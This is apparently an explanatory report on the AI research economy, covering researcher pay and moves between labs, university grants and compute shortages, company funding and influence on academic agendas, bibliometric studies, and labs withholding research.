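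American universities still appear to attract foreign computing students. According to the Computing Research Association, international applications for computing doctorates rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025 among departments that reported every year. The number of applicants has probably grown less, because some people submit many applications. Despite the rise in applications, new enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15 per cent in 2025. The association thinks visa and immigration problems probably contributed to a steeper fall in master's enrolment and may also have affected doctorates.

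### Why a few people earn so much

Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad*. An offer like that makes more sense next to the lab's compute bill. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 2 per cent less. The saving is:

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

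The offer to the Meta recruit works out at $62.5 million a year. For a lab with an annual budget of $5 billion, that pays for itself if the lab can expect a gain of 1.25 per cent. A one-in-four chance of a 5 per cent gain would be enough, even though the lab would most likely get nothing. The $5 billion figure is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic spent well over that in the first half of 2026 alone.

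For a university group that spends $1 million a year on compute, the same 2 per cent saving is worth $20,000, so universities have trouble matching these salaries even when they value the researcher just as highly. The cost of compute also makes these researchers scarce, because only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs, which means few people learn how to manage one.

A researcher's salary depends on competing offers as well as on how much the researcher saves the lab. If the researcher's next-best offer is $1 million, the lab can pay slightly more than that and keep the rest of the saving. Pay approaches the value of the work only when several labs with similar budgets want the same person, as they have in recent years.

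The calculation also attributes the whole saving to one person, although teams do the research on large models. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's prize-winning protein system, has 29 authors. If ten people were each essential to a $100 million saving, each could truthfully say that the lab would have lost all of it without them, but the lab cannot pay them a total of $1 billion.

Luck also makes researchers' ability hard to judge. If 1,000 equally able researchers try equally promising ideas and ten of the ideas work, those ten researchers look exceptional, and recruiters have little other evidence to use. The lab that bids the most for one of them has probably also overestimated that person the most.

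Ideas also leak between labs, so a technique that produces savings gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals learn it. New employees may bring such techniques with them, in which case part of their salary pays for a competitor's methods. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

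This makes salary weak evidence of how much one person contributed, but it doesn't make star pay irrational, because a lab with a multibillion-dollar compute bill can afford to be wrong about most of its stars. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* also objects to the effect of such pay on science, warning that wealthy research institutions will copy the tech companies and compete for stars with money, when AI could instead help junior researchers who have few resources.

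No comparable study covers pay since 2021. The closest substitute is probably the personnel costs in Anthropic's filing. Dividing the costs for the first half of 2026 by the number of employees at the end of September gives almost $600,000 per person, and the figure would be higher if the company had fewer staff earlier in the year. This average covers every kind of employee and doesn't show the range of pay, so it can't be compared directly with the Census figures.

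### Moves between labs

Zeki has also counted the people who leave one lab for another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compiled it from public information in August 2026, so it can include engineers who have never published, but it misses people who don't list their jobs online. Zeki shared the analysis exclusively with Fortune. Because Zeki sells such data, it benefits from a striking result, and its figures need checking against an independent source. The AI Index figures on gender and migration cannot serve as that check, since Zeki supplied them too.

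In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about 2. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

This ratio depends heavily on growth. If two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, one that doubles in size has to hire 1,100 people, a ratio of 11. One that grows by a tenth hires 200, a ratio of 2, although its staff were no more likely to leave. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by 152 per cent a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind, so growth alone could explain much of the difference between the labs.

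DeepMind's share of hiring by AI labs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. This is better evidence that DeepMind has lost ground, although the fall partly reflects how many jobs its rivals created there.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. These researchers have far more choice of employer than people in most professions, but much of that choice is between companies with very large compute budgets and broadly similar plans.

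Some of the people who moved were very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, one of DeepMind's two Nobel laureates, left for Anthropic, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold team soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a company called Discovery Loop. By then 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left.

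Other labs have also struggled to keep staff. Meta spent heavily to recruit for its superintelligence group, but several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on automated AI research, which uses AI systems to do AI researchers' work, including building the next systems.

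Pay is only one of the reasons people give. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab but ended up building products for Google. Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's stricter publishing rules also put people off, though their main evidence is the timing.

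Researchers also told Axios that they cared about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". These reasons are hard to check, because few people will tell a reporter that they moved for the money, and a lab with more compute usually has more money too. According to one anonymous source, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are joining for the pay rather than the mission.

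Some researchers are in a hurry because they expect AI to take over more of their work and leave them with less bargaining power. It makes sense for them to take the best offer now, even from a lab whose plans they like less. The same expectation gives labs a reason to pay heavily for people who can automate research, since a lab that succeeds will need fewer expensive researchers.

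## Funding disclosures and compute surveys: what universities depend on

Most established professors stay at their universities despite the higher pay at AI labs. They still need money for students and chips for experiments, and governments and companies provide much of both. The evidence for this comes from academics' funding disclosures and from surveys of the compute they can use.

### Grants and students

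University groups pay their students from grants, and papers at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS help them win the next grant. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) say that, in their experience, universities also treat grants as a sign of excellence when judging professors. Young professors therefore have good reason to pick topics that funders already want to support.

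Governments are the funders that papers name most often. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many purposes, submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about 15 per cent of the papers named a type of funder. Of these, 85.5 per cent named a government, 29.3 per cent a company and 10.3 per cent a foundation, with some naming more than one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) requires researchers to acknowledge its funding, and companies may not require this, so the figures probably understate company funding.

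Congress has so far rejected the deepest cuts to the NSF. President Trump asked for about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, compared with roughly $9.1 billion the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress approved $8.75 billion, which the American Institute of Physics describes as a 3.4 per cent cut that left the research account flat. For 2027, the president asked for $3.96 billion and a House bill would provide $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate was still drafting its bill in May 2026.

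Allen and Taufer report that in fiscal 2025 the NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants with the same total funding, and the success rate dropped from 26 to 19 per cent. Applicants now have to write more than five proposals on average to win a grant, up from about four. Allen and Taufer think money is moving towards fewer, larger projects, but the figures would be the same if the NSF had begun paying for several years of a grant at once.

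The administration also cancelled hundreds of NSF grants on subjects such as diversity and environmental justice, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. In an Ithaka S+R (2026) survey of researchers in many disciplines, 8 per cent said they had lost a federal grant in 2025.

Governments can also steer research by offering money for particular topics at short notice. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced $293 million for AI in science and gave applicants about six weeks to apply for the first phase. Allen and Taufer point out that this short deadline favours universities that already have teams and grant-writing staff. These universities are pulling ahead anyway. In a group of 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but hardly changed at the 25th.

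### How much compute academics have

A university group usually owns a few graphics chips (GPUs) and shares a campus cluster that may have a few hundred better ones. It can also apply for time on national supercomputers. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, some academics also use the internal clusters of Google, Meta or Nvidia through internships and joint projects.

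Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what compute they could use for one experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting compute, partly because renting costs so much more than buying. A machine with eight A100 GPUs, then common in data centres, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn on a shared cluster. The respondents were volunteers found by word of mouth and on social media, so the sample is weak, but Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in their much larger collection of papers.

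Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such hardware can train. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s with ordinary settings would take 41 days. The team tested combinations of known techniques, such as dividing the model between GPUs to free memory for larger batches of data, and cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days. Even if the trillion-parameter model that 30,000 H100s could train in about three months fitted into the memory of four A100s, training it on them would take more than 5,000 years.

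Hardware has improved since then. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPU details extracted from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The median paper's hardware could perform 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, about 14 times as many. Even so, only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used more than eight. Papers with company authors tended to use more powerful hardware, so the typical university group probably has less computing power than these figures suggest.

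The compute behind notable AI models has grown much faster. Allen and Taufer estimate that it doubles about every five months, or 12 times in five years, which multiplies it by about 4,000. Their figure measures the total work in a training run, while Chen and colleagues measured hardware speed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Spending shows the same gap. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and, according to Schneier on Security, are expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. The NSF's entire budget for 2026 is slightly less than the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months.

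### What universities can and cannot study

A group with four GPUs cannot run controlled experiments on large models. To find out why a model works well, a researcher would train it several times, changing one thing each time, such as the data or the network design. A company that already has a working model has less reason to pay for this. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given the objective too much credit.

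Academics can take a model that somebody else has trained and test it for bias, study its inner workings, adapt it to a new task or make it cheaper to run. Theoretical work needs few chips or none. Only 13.3 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. University researchers led 4,851 of the papers and company researchers led 1,425. The papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often, so much of this academic work depends on companies continuing to publish their models.

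More compute also seems to add little to a paper's influence. In 2020–2023, the 20 per cent of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the GPU capacity that Chen and colleagues could measure, but received only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that ten times as much capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. This comparison omits many papers, because only 38.5 per cent of the full set gave both the model and the number of GPUs.

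*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they worried more about talent and data than about compute. It also found little evidence that company researchers used much more compute than academics. These results are hard to reconcile with the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, in which two-thirds of respondents rated their computing clusters three out of five or lower.

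One explanation is that researchers choose projects that suit their hardware, so they don't feel short of it. Citation counts have a similar problem because they leave out experiments that no university could afford to run. The evidence shows that academics can do influential work with a few GPUs, but it reveals much less about the work they have had to give up.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should not try to compete at the frontier. They want academics to judge the quality of research, keep track of where data and results come from, and act as a counterweight to private interests. Acting as a counterweight is harder for academics who take money from the companies concerned.

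### Company money

Companies support academics through joint appointments, fellowships for doctoral students and sponsorship of conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) summarises earlier research on what each side gains from working together. Academics get data, expensive equipment and more influence on society, while companies get public trust, access to public funding and contact with people they may want to hire.

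Sponsors' employees also help set the agenda at conferences. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked at the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, whose organisers included four heads of AI at big banks.

The same paper, by the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, has the best-known count of professors with company funding. The brothers listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, at any point in their careers.

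| Professors | Company funding | None listed | Unknown | Funded, as a share of those known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (267) | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 (49) | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Many professors published so little about their funding that the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. The 58 per cent that news reports picked out for ethics authors is also the figure for AI professors in general, so these numbers are no evidence that companies favoured people who write about ethics. When the brothers also counted student fellowships and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known records had a tie to one of the companies. That measure counts an internship from many years ago the same as a current grant.

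### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but lawyers often chose the projects. They turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds.

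The brothers do not claim that technology companies have a similar plan. They argue that academics will adjust their proposals to suit a funder even if nobody asks them to. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who refused Google's money, made a related point at NeurIPS in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Abebe said that one person may keep funding and research apart, but if many people take money from the same source, the field will move towards work that suits the funder.

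Many computer scientists disliked the comparison. Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" (Williams, *The paper has been very divisive*, 2021). Google told The Register that it had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that its programmes give unrestricted funding (*Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*, 2021). That is a fair answer to the charge that Google dictates results, but a professor who wants a second grant may still avoid annoying the company.

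The brothers concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's harms are harder to show than a death from lung cancer. The tobacco companies' intentions became public only through lawsuits, and there are no comparable documents about AI funding. A more basic weakness is that the study counts who received money but doesn't test whether anyone's research changed.

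A newer study comes closer to such a test, though its subject is research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of these companies, or written a paper with someone who worked there. Only 20 per cent of the articles mentioned a tie anywhere. These figures may be low, because public records showed only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on journal editors' CVs.

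Articles with company ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Company money may draw researchers' attention away from products and towards users, or companies may simply support people who already study users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot prove redirection. Articles with ties also drew about twice as much attention, and Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that AI papers funded by large technology companies were cited more than other AI papers.

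### Disclosure, shared compute and private gifts

Better disclosure is the easiest remedy. NeurIPS began requiring statements of financial conflicts in 2020, but Bosten and Kleinberg found that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, still had no such rule. They suggest adding a checkbox. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that a central body could manage company funding for elite universities, but he expected resistance from the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) opposes separating academia from industry completely, because companies hold data that academics cannot get elsewhere.

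The main American attempt to give academics another source of compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computers, data and models from government agencies and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent version.

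The award comes to $7 million a year for a web portal, training and coordination. It does not pay for research or hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the NSF's call for bids. The chips will still have to come from the partners, so NAIRR may ease the shortage without making academics much less dependent on companies. Switzerland had a more ambitious plan for a pool of 10,000 H100s for all its universities, more than 30 times as many as Princeton bought.

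Private donors have also offered support. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, pledged $100 million in 2025 to start the Laude Institute, which supports academic computer scientists who publish their work openly. In its first large grant, the institute promised a new laboratory at Berkeley $3 million a year for five years. Each year's payment would buy 100 H100s at the price Khandelwal and colleagues used, about $30,000 each, but that would leave no money to pay students.

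## Publication and citation records: how far companies set the research agenda

Papers show what researchers did with their money and chips, and databases let analysts count those papers by author, employer and funder. This counting, called bibliometrics, supplies most of the figures in the debate over whether companies set the agenda for the whole field.

Much of that debate starts from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They also found that, across 20 benchmarks, a company, alone or with a university, held the record 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.

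Ahmed and colleagues argued that the models companies use in products often also advance basic research, so whoever builds them can steer that research too. They wanted enough people outside the companies to be able to audit the companies' models or build alternatives, rather than for universities to have any particular share of the field. Their figures show who produces the work, but not whether companies changed what anyone else chose to study. The figures also count a paper with one company author among ten the same as a paper written entirely at Google.

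### More models, fewer leading papers

Companies still make most notable AI models. Stanford HAI counts 95 released in 2025, of which companies made 87 (91.6 per cent) on their own and universities made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations, so the list doesn't cover every model released.

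In 2024 companies produced 11.5 per cent of AI publications in computer science and universities produced 68.1 per cent. Among each year's 100 most cited papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. By that measure alone, companies' power would appear to have shrunk by two-thirds in two years. But the six must exclude papers that companies wrote with other institutions, because Google alone contributed to seven of the hundred and Microsoft to five. The list could also change as recent papers collect more citations.

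### Papers that companies pay for

Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers by funder instead of by the authors' employers. They used 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences and took 78,333 funder names from Scopus, a commercial database whose funding data comes mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One person looked up the most frequent names and marked a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the remaining names for variants of those companies' names, and the final list had 3,136 entries. It includes companies of any size, although the paper's title refers to "Big Tech".

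By this measure, companies funded 0.6 per cent of papers in 1998, 4 per cent in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2020. The share then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are far below the 38 per cent in *Science*, partly because company employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder, so many of their papers were probably counted as having no funding. The database did not include NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and another conference took its place.

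The citation results cover papers from 2018 to 2022:

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index as a share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public body or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit money and 2 per cent of the rest. These percentages match the last column of the table, which divides each group's h-index by its number of papers. This makes the groups hard to compare. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The h-index also grows more slowly than the number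 of papers, so the calculation favours groups with fewer papers.

Comparing medians is fairer, and company-funded papers are still well ahead. But the type of funding is a weak predictor of how often a particular paper will be cited. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 and concluded that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8 per cent.

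They also propose the Citation Preference Ratio, which divides the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if citations were spread evenly over all papers. If company-funded work made up 10 per cent of papers and received 15 per cent of citations, its ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for company-funded papers passed 1 in 2021, while their share of all papers was falling.

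The paper's claims about insularity and recency are weaker. To measure insularity, Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to other company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group by more than that, so the "greater insularity" in the title is hard to justify. The average work cited in a company-funded paper was 4.79 years old, about seven weeks newer than the average of 4.92 years for a paper with public or non-profit funding.

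Even a large gap in citations would not show that companies set the agenda. Researchers often cite the paper that introduced PyTorch because they used the software. Someone who uses it to study birdsong relies on a tool from Meta, but Meta did not shape their choice of topic. Others cite a company's paper to criticise it, or because it reports the score they are trying to beat. Companies also recruit students and professors who already have a following, in which case the citations attracted the money. A convincing study would have to compare researchers who changed topic after receiving a company's money or model with similar researchers who received neither.

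### Papers that companies and universities write together

Companies could also influence academics by working with them. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, measured how often the two collaborate, using about 127,000 AI papers posted between 2021 and 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, say that companies want to publicise results quickly and care less about academic esteem, so arXiv may hold more of their work than journals do.

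Maganur and Kejriwal divide the observed share of joint papers by the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Suppose that half of all authors are academics, the other half work for companies, and every paper has two authors. A random pair is made up of two academics 25 per cent of the time and two company researchers 25 per cent of the time, so it is mixed the other 50 per cent. If only 10 per cent of papers are actually mixed, the index is:

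10% ÷ 50% = 0.2

The calculation has to allow for team size, because larger teams are more likely to be mixed by chance. A random team of five from the same population would be mixed about 94 per cent of the time. Average team size grew from 4.4 authors to 5.5 over the period, which would have raised a simple count of joint papers even if teams had formed at random.

In most months the index was between 0.23 and 0.37. But more than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 such papers from each year by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions, which raised the usual range to between 0.33 and 0.47.

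They interpret the low values as a sign of a divide between universities and companies, perhaps caused by unequal access to compute. Random mixing is an odd standard, though, because people mostly write with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues. The staff of two neighbouring universities would probably also score well below 1. The trend is more informative. After the adjustment, joint papers made up 27 per cent of the total in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2025, and papers by companies alone stayed at about 9 per cent, even though the number of papers more than tripled. Companies have not drawn a growing share of academics into joint work, and there is little sign here that the divide has widened.

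Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined who leads joint work. Of the 20,549 papers at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023, 1,919 were joint papers between industry and academia. In most years, an academic was first author on about 80 per cent of the joint papers, and in AI the first author usually does the writing.

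Yamauchi and Katsurai then trained a language model to predict from an abstract whether a paper was joint or had no company author. When the two kinds were equally common, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. They conclude that the two kinds differ little in content.

This is weaker evidence against company influence than it seems, because a first author with a university address may be a doctoral student on a company internship, working on a problem the company chose. The similarity in content could mean that companies leave their academic partners alone, or that they have influenced the field so thoroughly that academics work on the same problems without them. The study also provides little evidence about the American frontier labs, because Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba took part in the most joint papers at these conferences, while OpenAI mostly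 publishes elsewhere.

### What companies study and what they neglect

Klinger and colleagues compared the subjects of papers directly and found that company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute. These researchers did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses such as health. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the values that papers express. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, they also found a growing presence of big technology companies.

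*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of company and university research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Company papers increasingly dealt with testing and with alignment (here, training a model to behave as intended), both of which mostly happen before release. Universities had come to do most of the work on bias and other ethical problems.

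The 2025 preprint by Strauss and colleagues also reports a keyword search for risks that arise once people are using a model. The counts below are weighted, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
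| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |

For their size, companies published more than universities on accuracy, which matters to every paying customer, and much less on misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't their customers. This is roughly the pattern that commercial motives would produce. However, the numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. All the risks in the search together accounted for only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

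Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial pressure and a belief in catastrophic risks from future models. Their counts are consistent with both causes but cannot be used to tell them apart. Whether the pattern is a gap depends partly on which risks one fears most, since a researcher who expects models to escape human control would want companies to concentrate on alignment. Companies may also study misuse of their products without publishing the results, because only they have full records of what users do.

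In the same preprint, the five companies had 119,845 citations and the six universities 78,858, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers. A single paper can change such totals substantially. OpenAI's total of 17,709 left out citations of its paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. Including them would have raised the company's total by nearly three-quarters.

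### Research that companies keep to themselves

All these counts depend on what companies choose to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an earlier review, lists reasons why a company might not publish safety work. The results could help a competitor, or nobody may want to spend time writing them up. Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell somewhat between 2023 and 2024 at most of the institutions they studied, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind.

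The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. The delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today.

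Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All these details come from one newspaper's mostly anonymous sources. If they are right, the published record makes DeepMind look less productive than it is and Google's models look better than the company's own scientists know them to be.

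Start-ups publish even less. In a preprint posted in July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, and colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their researchers as first or last author. In 2025 the companies together accounted for about one AI paper in 1,000. OpenAI had nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had written five or more qualifying papers. Celina Zhao of *Science* wrote an account of the study, which Roughly Daily reprints in *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*.

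The preprint leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which aren't start-ups. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Zhao that the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or trained parameters for others to check and build on its work. US companies look little better by that standard, though leading Chinese companies release more. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

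Companies have good commercial reasons to withhold AI research. A drug company can publish a discovery because a patent protects it. Google also patented parts of the transformer, but rivals built their products on the published design. Mohamed Abdalla, who had earlier compared technology companies' funding with the tobacco industry's, doubts that anyone pays Google to use the patented parts.

Companies may publish fewer papers even as their power grows. A lab with a weak model and few customers gains a lot from publishing, because papers attract recruits and encourage outsiders to improve its methods, and it has little to lose if a rival copies them. Once the lab has a leading model and billions in revenue, a single useful paper could help rivals enough to outweigh the prestige it brings. Outsiders who want to study the best systems then have to work with the finished product, on the company's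 terms. They can measure what it does, but they can't see which experiments failed or what the company tried first.

A lab might also publish less because it has less to report. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some of the drop in papers may therefore come from DeepMind moving away from the kind of science it used to publish. The drop is unlikely to reflect a general decline, since only OpenAI released more notable models than Google in 2025.

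The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more directly than paper counts do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models, from the sources of training data to the number of users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

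Both changes partly reflect how the team collected and scored the data, not just how companies behaved. Scores rose in 2024 largely because the team began asking companies to submit reports, and many used them to disclose new information. In 2025 the team rewrote the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

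IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and isn't racing to build the most capable model. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

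One of the 100 questions is how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release a model. The answer would be better evidence of a lab's priorities than its list of papers, because it would cover unpublished work too. But training compute is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

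## Surveys and structured interviews: what company and university researchers believe

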